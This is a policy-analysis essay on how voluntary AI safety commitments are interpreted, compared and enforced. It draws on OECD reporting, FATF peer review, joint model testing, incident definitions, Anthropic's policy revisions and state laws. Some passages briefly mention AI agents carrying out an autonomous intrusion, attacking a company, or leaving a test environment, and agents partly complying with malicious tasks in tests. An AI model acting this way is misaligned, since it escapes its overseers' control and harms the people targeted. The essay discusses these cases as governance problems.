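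Some European companies already find the Commission too quiet. Days before its AI Act enforcement powers took effect, an AI system carried out what a trade body for small technology firms called the first autonomous intrusion on record. The trade body described Europe's response as "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

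Dialogue is quicker than litigation and probably fixes more problems. But when the AI Office tells one company what the text means, other companies and the public may not find out. Publishing the answers without the company's name would take the AI Office little effort.

### When the company judges itself

The White House, Seoul and Paris texts do not name an interpreter, so each company interprets its own promises. For example, in handling its Astra model in August 2026, OpenAI decided what "halt further development" meant, when the rule began to apply and whether its safeguards were good enough to release the model. It may have been right each time, but an outsider who disagreed had no one to appeal to.

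Companies have some good arguments for continuing to interpret the text themselves, and the best is speed. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be critically dangerous, and an average National Contact Point case takes more than thirty times as long. OpenAI also knew far more about Astra than any outside panel could have learned in that time. And some companies might refuse to sign a text if an outsider would decide what it means.

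The argument from knowledge is weaker than it looks because it conflates technical questions with questions of interpretation. Testers are needed to find out whether Astra could break into a hardened network, but whether "halt further development" allows a partial pause is mostly a question of language and purpose. A panel with a lawyer and a couple of engineers could answer it without seeing the model, just as the Dutch office decided what meaningful engagement with drivers requires without having built a ride-hailing app.

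Capture is a more serious worry, because an interpreter that companies choose and pay has a reason to please them. Governments are not neutral either. Britain and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, both want AI companies to invest. Even the EU taskforce consists of the signatories and their regulator, so nobody on it represents the people a loose reading would endanger. Fixed terms, several sources of money and published reasons would all help. So would letting anyone submit questions, because companies could not then keep awkward ones off the agenda. None of this removes the risk, but an imperfect outsider is still better than a company interpreting its own promise, because the company is captured from the start.

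For the Seoul commitments, a modest version would be a panel that gives non-binding answers to questions about the text and the frameworks companies publish under it. A company that rejected an answer would have to say so publicly and explain why. This would require less of companies than the EU code does, and the other signatories would learn something useful if a company could not accept even this.

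Delay would remain a problem. If such a panel had been asked about Astra on 7 August and had taken 30 days, it would have answered on 6 September, three days after the release. The panel could require the stricter reading to apply in the meantime, but OpenAI would then have had to stop all work on the model over a question that might have been easy to answer. Such a halt is reasonable when the danger crosses borders and is irreversible, but probably excessive otherwise.

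Questions about what a rule means are easier to settle early. When OpenAI published its rule in 2025 about halting development, it was already clear that "halt" might mean a full stop or a partial one. A panel could have decided which before there was a model to delay.

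## How to compare what signatories do

After a panel decides what "halt further development" means, someone still has to find out which companies halt. If each company describes its conduct in its own format, readers cannot easily tell whether two companies behave differently or describe the same behavior differently. Signatories can make their conduct easier to compare by answering the same questions, inspecting one another against the same standard, or running the same tests.

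| Method | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Common reporting | What each signatory says it does | Whether it does it |
| Peer review | Whether rules exist and, less certainly, whether they work | Whether the standard is strict enough |
| Shared testing | How a model performs under stated conditions | What performance is good enough |

### Common reporting under the Hiroshima code

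The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a voluntary reporting framework for the code. Organisations answer 39 questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. The questions fall into seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, transparency about AI systems, internal governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

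By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported, though the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the first round. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed all 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. Nine of the organisations were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, with one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen were large, and three had fewer than ten employees. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*.

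The reports are hard to compare. They run from nine pages to 60. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems in their own products or work. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. If one company says its policy is to test every model before release, and another describes the tests it ran on its latest model, a reader cannot tell which of them tests more.

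Some of the trouble came from the wording of the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" A company can answer such a question without explaining how it does X. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to say they had policies but gave little detail about how they kept personal information out of training data. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Some developers of the largest models relied heavily on links to their own policies, which they can rewrite after submitting the report.

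An advantage of the loose format is that very different organisations could take part. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. A form designed for OpenAI would have given readers little information about a consultancy with eight staff. But companies may also prefer loose questions because comparison would expose their weaknesses. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the reporting organisations and met objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports.

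Bogen and colleagues recommend a mix of fixed and open questions, different guidance for developers and deployers, and a record of which parts an outsider has audited. They also suggest more specific questions, such as who has authority to decide in a high-risk situation and whether the safety team is independent of the product team. The easiest improvement is probably to require organisations to mark each practice as "in place" or "planned", since this would reveal no secrets.

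The OECD has since released a second version of the framework to attract more deployers and other providers. That will make differences between roles matter more. The OECD will use reports it received by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

Even a vague report can help show where signatories' interpretations differ. If one company answers a question about severe risks by discussing privacy and another by discussing pathogens, their answers are a written record of how each interprets the term.

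### Peer review by the Financial Action Task Force

Someone has to check such answers, and governments have checked one another's on money laundering for decades. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies extend its reviews to more than 200 jurisdictions.

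FATF gives each jurisdiction two separate sets of ratings:

| | Rules adopted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| FATF's name for it | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
| Number of ratings | 40, one for each recommendation | 11, one for each intended outcome |
| Satisfactory ratings | Compliant, largely compliant | High, substantial |
| Unsatisfactory ratings | Partially compliant, non-compliant | Moderate, low |

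Suppose a country passes a law requiring every company to register its true owners. The country can earn a good rating for the law, but it should get a poor rating for results if criminals register false names and no official checks them.

An evaluation has nine main steps under FATF's procedures for its current round. The steps here are from a version written before the round began, so details may have changed.

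1. **Choosing the team.** FATF appoints five or six experts, mostly from other member governments. They must include specialists in law, finance and law enforcement.
2. **Setting the scope.** The team and the country discuss where the risks are greatest and try to agree on what to examine most closely. The team has the final say. Other governments report on how well the country cooperates with them.
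3. **Checking the rules.** The team reviews the country's laws on paper and sends it two drafts for comment.
4. **Collecting evidence of results.** About four months before the visit, the country explains how it achieves each of the 11 outcomes, with examples and data.
5. **Visiting.** The team usually spends 13 to 16 working days in the country. It meets officials and private firms, and can see the firms alone if an official's presence might stop them from speaking freely.
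6. **Drafting and review.** The country comments on two drafts of the full report. Three outside reviewers check whether the team has interpreted the standards correctly and consistently with earlier decisions, but they cannot change the report.
7. **Meeting face to face.** The team and the country try to resolve their remaining disagreements.
8. **Adopting the report.** FATF's members discuss it at a plenary meeting, usually for three to four hours, and can order changes by consensus. The result is FATF's own report, so the team does not have the last word.
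9. **Following up.** FATF monitors whether the country fixes the problems. Countries now face evaluation every six years and have three years to fix key deficiencies or risk a public listing, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*.

At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the plenary. The outside reviewers and the plenary account for much of that time, but they also make the ratings comparable. If one team reads a recommendation more generously than earlier teams did, the reviewers can point this out and the members can correct it. Nobody does this kind of checking for the Seoul commitments.

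### The gap between rules and results

FATF (2022) published results for the 120 jurisdictions it and its partners had evaluated since 2013:

| Share with satisfactory ratings | Rules adopted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other jurisdictions, through regional bodies | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |
| Transparency about who owns companies | 52% | 9% |

FATF's text describes the 76 per cent as a share of countries, but a note to its chart suggests the first three rows are averages across ratings.

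The comparison also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because FATF updated the ratings for rules where possible when countries later improved their laws, but took the ratings for results from the original evaluations. On the recommendation about assessing risk, these updates raised the share of satisfactory ratings from just over half to 75 per cent.

Timing cannot explain every gap between rules and results, however. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) judges both Belgium's rules and its results as they stood at a visit in early 2025. ACAMS's *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025) reports that Belgium had satisfactory ratings on 33 of the 40 recommendations but only two of the 11 outcomes. Malaysia had satisfactory ratings on six outcomes the same year.

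The most common criticism of such reviews is that they teach countries to pass inspections. FATF partly agrees, writing that many countries take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their risk assessments in the year before the assessors arrived. Still, an inspection does some good if it finally gets a government to assess its risks. FATF also credits its reviews with the improvement in countries' rules since 2012, when only 36 per cent of ratings for rules were satisfactory.

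The ratings for results have a different weakness, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder without getting caught. Assessors have to judge from evidence such as investigations, convictions and confiscated assets, which two careful teams could weigh differently. Outsiders cannot easily check how a team weighed it, because drafts and discussions are confidential. The reviews may also be unfair, since most of the jurisdictions under review are not members of the body that sets the standards.

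An AI review could use the same two ratings. OpenAI would earn the first for having a rule that halts development at a critical threshold, and the second would depend on what it did when Astra reached that threshold. Most existing scorecards, including the study of the White House commitments, rely largely on published documents, so they cover rules more than results.

Governments would make better reviewers than rival companies, which could learn trade secrets or gain from a competitor's bad rating. But an evaluation that takes more than a year would be too slow for deciding whether a company may release a model. It would suit less urgent questions better, such as whether a company has followed its own framework across several releases.

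### What happened when three institutes tested one model

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI, ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise, which was meant to study methods, not to judge the model.

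All three institutes gave the model school maths problems and a reading test. The reading test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make up an answer. The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English.

| Score out of 100 | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Maths, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
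| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step, but Singapore's score was 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different software rules to extract its final answer. Once they corrected these differences, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

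The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately given the model different instructions. Britain and Singapore used basic ones, while the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its prompt. The American score was 9.4 points above Britain's.

If a commitment had set a threshold of 80 on this reading test, the American institute would have reported that the model crossed it, and the other two would have reported that it did not. None would have made a mistake, because they measured different things: how the model does with ordinary instructions, and how it does when someone works to get the best out of it. The second is usually the better measure for a dangerous capability, because a determined attacker will also make that effort. For a customer-service product, ordinary instructions may be more realistic.

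The network of institutes now has ten members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but that how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. It also says that they should record each change they make to improve a model's performance, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

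Some differences in test method have little effect on the results. In the network's third exercise, institutes gave two models hacking challenges and varied the test conditions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found no significant effect from changing the instructions or removing individual software tools. On the harder set of challenges, doubling the amount of text one model could process barely helped it. More randomness in the answers hurt one model but not the other. The choice of challenges made the biggest difference. Drafters should therefore find out which test conditions change the result before they fix a long list of them in a commitment.

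### When the testers disagree about what counts as a pass

The third exercise also covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents, meaning they could use tools such as email to carry out tasks. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, some openly criminal and others innocent but easy to handle unsafely. People and two other AI models judged the same records to decide whether the agents had behaved safely.

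The better agent passed about 46 per cent of its tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. But the AI judges often disagreed with the human judges, one in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent, depending on the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human judges failed it for partly complying, while the AI judges sometimes passed it because it had not finished the task.

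People also disagreed with one another on hard questions, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. An assessor who considers this normal medical care will pass the agent, while one who considers it a privacy breach will fail it. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test. That would make the scores consistent, but someone would first have to choose a view of privacy, and privacy laws differ between countries.

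### Crosswalks between standards

A company that has signed several texts may want to use one test report for all of them. A crosswalk, which is a table that matches the requirements of one standard with those of another, shows where the same evidence meets both. The first step is often to match terms. For example, NAAIMES uses "capability elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can really do, while guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, uses "performance optimisation".

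The harder job is to compare how demanding the requirements are. Take the requirement of external validity, which means that results from a test should also hold in the real world:

| Text | What it requires | Match with the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3 | Evaluations must demonstrate external validity | – |
| NAAIMES guidance | Test conditions should reflect real use as far as is practical | Partial |
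| Paris declaration | Signatories will build common evaluation methods; validity is not mentioned | None yet |

Suppose a company tests a medical chatbot with multiple-choice questions because realistic conversations with patients would cost too much. It might satisfy the guidance by explaining why a better test was impractical, but the EU code would require evidence that the test results predict how the chatbot behaves with patients. A crosswalk that only ticked both texts would hide this difference, so each row should state whether the match is full, partial or missing.

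Crosswalks help find duplicate work and gaps, but they compare only wording. A crosswalk between the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones would put "safety" beside *anquan* without showing whether the signatories mean the same thing.

The Paris signatories have also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, according to the text from the Government of the Netherlands. The format will help most if it includes the prompts, limits and scoring rules, because the 2024 exercise showed how little readers can learn from a score alone.

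### What counts as an incident

Tests show what a model does under controlled conditions. Incident reports can show what happens outside them, but only if companies count the same events. Several speakers raised this at a high-level UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports:

- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.
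- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security.
- Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had suffered an attack by AI agents in July, suggested making companies share full traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

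These proposals would not all cover the same events. The invented cases below show how much depends on the definition:

| Event | Did harm occur? | Did the company lose control? | Does it matter to global security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and staff stop it within minutes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A health chatbot recommends wrong doses and injures 40 people | Yes | No | No |
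| Criminals use a model to plan a biological attack, and police arrest them first | No | No | Yes |

Three companies could each report one incident this year and be counting different kinds of events. Since 2024, the OECD has defined an incident as an event that leads to harm and a hazard as one that plausibly could. If one company's chatbot caused harm and the other two companies reported events that plausibly could have, only the first company had an incident under the OECD definition.

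In the Paris declaration, signatories "recognize the value" of aligning on how to classify incidents, but the declaration doesn't provide a shared classification. They also recognize the value of sharing information about serious cyber and AI control incidents and other warning signs of serious harm. That wording probably covers the escaped agent and the planned attack, but it fits the chatbot less easily.

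Some governments and campaigners would object to leaving the chatbot out. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes a February meeting where many participants, particularly from the Global South, said that safety was first about harms already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. Participants broadly agreed on preventing harm but not on which harms to put first, a disagreement one of them called a "tyranny of small differences". The participants suggested working together on present harms without waiting for agreement on concepts.

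A reporting form could accommodate both groups by using a broad definition and asking separately what harm occurred, whether the company lost control, and what could have happened next. A health ministry could then search the reports for injuries, and a security agency could search them for losses of control. The disadvantage is that a broad definition produces many minor reports.

The number of reports would still be a poor way to rank companies, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more escapes than one that hardly looks. Full traces would let outsiders classify events for themselves, but might also reveal trade secrets or unfixed security flaws.

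### Agreeing on the score but not on what is acceptable

Suppose the signatories solve all these problems. They run the same test on the same model, with the same prompts and scoring rules, and all find that it refuses 99.9 per cent of requests for help with making a pathogen. If people make 100,000 such requests in a year, the model will help about 100 times.

One signatory might accept this because most of the people asking could never carry out an attack, while another might not because one success could kill thousands. They could also agree on how many successful attacks to expect and still disagree about whether the model's benefits justify the risk. Running the test again would not resolve either disagreement.

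OpenAI and Meta could disagree about a model that helps a biology graduate grow a known pathogen. A joint test could establish exactly how much the model helps, but the two companies would still measure that help against different baselines.

NAAIMES's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. That is sensible for a technical network, because its members have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. But the signatories then have to decide this themselves. They should do so before the test, because a company that already knows its model scored 99.9 per cent has an obvious reason to argue that this is enough.

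## How to respond when a signatory changes its commitment

A company that sets its standard before a test can still change it later. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that omits its earlier promise to pause whenever safeguards are not ready. Anyone who had relied on that promise then had to decide whether Anthropic had clarified it or retreated from it.

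A clarification spells out what a commitment already required, while a retreat lets the company do something it had promised not to do. The company's own label is weak evidence, because a company has much the same reason to call a retreat a clarification as governments have to call a treaty amendment an interpretation. It is better to compare the two versions clause by clause, checking whether the new text allows anything the old one forbade and whether it adds any duties. Large revisions often do both, so a single label for the whole document can mislead.

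### Version 3.0, clause by clause

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with *Version 3.0* (2026). "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against misuse of a model and its theft by anyone short of a government.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Do not train or deploy it, with an exception for what competitors do | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Retreat |
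| Help with radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 or stronger | No threshold | Retreat |
| A model that can do a junior researcher's whole job | Explain how the company has made the risks acceptable | No such duty | Retreat |
| Telling the US government that a model needs more than basic protection | Promised | Not mentioned | Retreat |
| Publishing a new version | Before it takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect | Small retreat |
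| Existing chemical and biological safeguards | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better | None |
| Reporting on risk | Summaries when it releases a model | A report every three to six months, which also covers the riskiest internal models | Tightening |

The first row matters most. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that would double the pace of AI research, but its security could not stop a foreign government from stealing the weights. Its closest rival is six months behind and has weak safeguards. Version 2.2 required protection against state-level theft for such a model, so Anthropic would have had to stop. A footnote let it lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent protection had passed the same threshold or would "imminently" pass it, but six months is probably too long to count as imminent.

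Under version 3.0, Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" have such a model, but six months probably counts as soon. It must also delay if all the competitors close to such a model have strong safety measures, but this rival doesn't. Anthropic could therefore proceed, so the change is a retreat, whether or not it was wise.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research institute GovAI, that the exception for competitors had already grown once before version 3.0. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended it to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A reader who compared only versions 2.2 and 3.0 would miss this earlier weakening of the commitment.

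The later revisions are smaller, but the same test works on them. They appear in the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

- Version 3.1 added that Anthropic might pause in situations the policy does not list. Version 3.0 had never prevented this, so the addition is a clarification.
- Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. That is a tightening.
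- Version 3.4 promises to show fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, where version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. That is a small retreat, and Anthropic gave its reason, which was to protect highly sensitive information as the company grows.

Version 3.3 is harder to classify because it narrowed the threshold for novel weapons in one respect and widened it in another. The threshold had covered models that "significantly help" a team make something far worse than COVID-19. It now covers models that can replace a scarce world-class specialist, even if the weapon would be only about as harmful as COVID-19. It may no longer cover models that help a team greatly without replacing the specialist. The only reason given in the change log is that the new threshold will "better track the threat model of concern".

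### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Such evidence is a weak basis for persuading other companies or governments to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

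A single company may also be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which says that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

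Version 3.0 mainly cites competition, arguing that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. This is a weaker reason for acting in February than it looks, because the policy concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", and the old footnote already covered such a situation.

A better argument, which Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it would mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. That is a real problem, but Anthropic could also have addressed it by letting an outside body decide when a model crosses a threshold.

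In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made later agreements between companies and governments harder. In the blogger's view, Anthropic now makes "no commitments, only statements of intent". The blogger still thanked Anthropic for announcing the change, because openly dropping a promise is better than silently breaking it later.

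This dispute is partly about how to read the policy. According to thezvi, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Hubinger now says his remark was about what the conditions were, not whether they would change. Both accounts fit the text, which set conditions for a pause but always let Anthropic revise them and included a procedure for doing so.

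The critics are right that Anthropic should have corrected the stronger reading of its commitment. A company that gains trust because people read its promise that way can hardly rely on a weaker reading when the promise becomes hard to keep. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the company, agree that it gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

Few of these critics want the old policy back. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted the company held to account. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, then warmed to it. They compared it with honoring the promise and falling behind, and with leaving the promise in place but using the exception, which would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an open change, but thought Anthropic could have added unconditional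 promises that were easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Other companies had made their restraint conditional before version 3.0. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards, within limits, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says the company's own adoption may depend on what others do. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has a similar effect without mentioning competitors' safeguards.

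The important difference between these clauses is what happens when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing:

| Framework | Starting point | What changes it | If evidence about rivals is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full safeguards | A rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards | Safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Full safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Safeguards stay |
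| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No duty to delay | Anthropic has a clear lead, or its rivals have strong safety measures | No duty to delay |

Evidence about rivals will often be missing. Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Under version 3.0, it leans towards continuing when it is uncertain. A company that wants to make its restraint conditional on what rivals do should instead have to show that a rival has been careless before relaxing any of its own commitments.

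Even a well-drafted clause has a drawback. Suppose two companies' models refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a third company releases an equally capable model that refuses 60 per cent. The first two might argue that they could drop to 61 per cent without adding much risk, since attackers would use the third model anyway. If a government then forced the third company to withdraw its model, attackers would switch to one that refuses 61 per cent instead of 99, so the clause would have made the government's action almost useless. A company that relaxes its safeguards for this reason should therefore also promise to restore them within a fixed period after the less safe model is withdrawn.

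### Notice, records and objections

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary company commitments as the weakest institutional design. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the paper borrows a useful test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what a company does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. When a signatory retreats from its commitment, the others can use notice and a public record to help with the first requirement, objections with the second, and loss of standing and the law with the third.

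The mildest response is to require **advance notice with reasons**. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish any change before it took effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, which may have met that requirement by a few hours but gave other signatories no time to object. A shared text could require 60 days' notice of any change that allows previously forbidden conduct, while letting companies tighten their policies immediately.

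**A public record of versions** lets outsiders check how a company labels a change. Anthropic keeps old versions online and provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the largest change of all. The change log describes eleven changes in version 2.0, but its entry for 3.0 only calls the policy a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. Because a redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, a table of dropped, changed and new promises would have been more useful, and Anthropic was in the best position to write one. METR's *Published company policies* also lists every version since 2023, so the record does not depend on Anthropic alone.

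**An objection by other signatories** has to rest on the shared text, because a company can rewrite its own framework but not what it promised to others. Version 2.2 said that it helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments. Version 3.0 dropped that sentence, but Anthropic is still a signatory, and the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above its thresholds has not changed. The British government, as a host of the Seoul summit, could have written:

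> Version 3.0 appears to let Anthropic continue in a case where version 2.2 required it to stop. We read paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments as still requiring a stop in that case. Please tell us within 30 days whether you agree and, if not, which words you rely on.

Anthropic would have to respond to such a letter by defending its reading of the Seoul text, which its announcement does not discuss. Competitors are less likely to write one, since they may want the same freedom. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like Anthropic's new risk reports.

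### Loss of standing

A signatory that retreats from a commitment can lose trust, influence or its place on the list. Anthropic has mostly lost trust so far. According to thezvi, its retreat was the second such disappointment, after employees had told people that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities and it later did. thezvi concludes that Anthropic's new promises should be given some weight, but not treated as true commitments.

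This penalty is easy to impose but unreliable. It falls on companies that admit to a change, while a company that quietly ignores its framework may escape it. It also depends on who is paying attention, and a bank that buys access to Claude may never have heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The organisers of a shared text could make the penalty fairer by keeping a status for each promise, such as "in force", "changed with notice" or "changed without notice". A company that announced it was weakening a promise would stay on the list of signatories, but readers could see that it no longer made the whole promise. The organisers could reasonably remove a signatory that refused to explain a change, but removing every company that revised its framework would discourage companies from publishing revisions.

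### California and New York

A company's voluntary framework can also become a legal duty that the state can enforce. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, does this for large developers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework.

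California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty for breaches, according to CalMatters' bill-tracking page *SB 53* (2025). Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so publicity may worry companies more than the fine.

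SB 53 lets a company rewrite almost everything in its framework, including its thresholds and safeguards. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it can do so after making the change. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification".

Suppose a framework says that the company will not release a model before outside testing. The company deletes that promise on 1 March and releases an untested model on 5 March. It publishes the new framework and its reasons on 31 March, 26 days after the release. The company would say it had complied with its framework as modified. The attorney general could reply that the published framework applied until the company published another. The attorney general's reading is better, because a duty to publish a framework and comply with it would mean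 little if a company could first change the framework in private.

It is also unclear how much of the Responsible Scaling Policy the law covers. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and version 3.0 of the policy says the company will address differing legal requirements in separate documents. A company could therefore put modest promises in the document that the state enforces and ambitious ones in another. A court that looked at what a document does rather than at its title might treat the second as enforceable too, but the company would have a fair argument that it had clearly marked which document was meant to meet its legal duties.

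Breaches are also hard to detect. One draft of SB 53 would have required independent auditors to check every year, starting in 2030, whether companies had substantially followed their own protocols, but the final law has no such requirement. The law protects employees who report violations, but legislators removed contractors from that protection. The attorney general will therefore often depend on an employee who knows what the framework says and is willing to report that the company ignored it.

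New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so repeated violations can cost more than in California.

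The version of RAISE that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own framework permitted the release. The enacted law lacks that ban, so a New York developer can loosen its own rules much as a Californian one can.

### Misleading statements

Consumer-protection law can apply to promises a company makes voluntarily, outside any legally required document. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company could therefore be liable if it advertises outside testing of every model but skips it for some.

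The FTC has also acted against a company that changed a promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, told customers that it would not share their data, then changed its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected. The company settled with the FTC in 2004. Companies may normally change a policy for the future, but they run a legal risk if they apply the change to people who already relied on the old one.

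This fits the Anthropic dispute only loosely. Many of the people who say they relied on the old policy were deciding where to work or which company to support, not buying a product. Anthropic also announced the change instead of continuing to advertise the old promise. A business customer that signed a long contract because of the pause commitment might have a better complaint, but it would need to show that the commitment affected its choice.

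If the FTC ever brought a case over a safety framework, much would depend on how specific the promise was. Someone could check a claim like "We test every model before release," and a customer might rely on it, while "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to mislead anyone.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

The main objection to punishing companies for breaking their commitments is that they will promise less. A lawyer who reads SB 53 might well advise a client to replace "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing".

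Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's separate compliance document shows that a company can keep its legal duties apart from its wider ambitions. Meta refused to sign the EU code, partly because of legal uncertainty. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing alone proves little, and Anthropic did not cite fear of penalties as a reason.

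Other evidence suggests the opposite. Version 3.0 removed the pause but added regular risk reports, and several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The laws also set a minimum, so a large developer in California can no longer avoid scrutiny by publishing no framework.

A good test would compare frameworks from before and after January 2026, at companies above and below California's revenue threshold, and count the promises that forbid specific conduct. That evidence is missing. Even if the number of promises fell, enforcement could still have helped. If companies went from making ten promises and keeping three to making five and keeping four, that would be an improvement, at least if the four were as important as the three.

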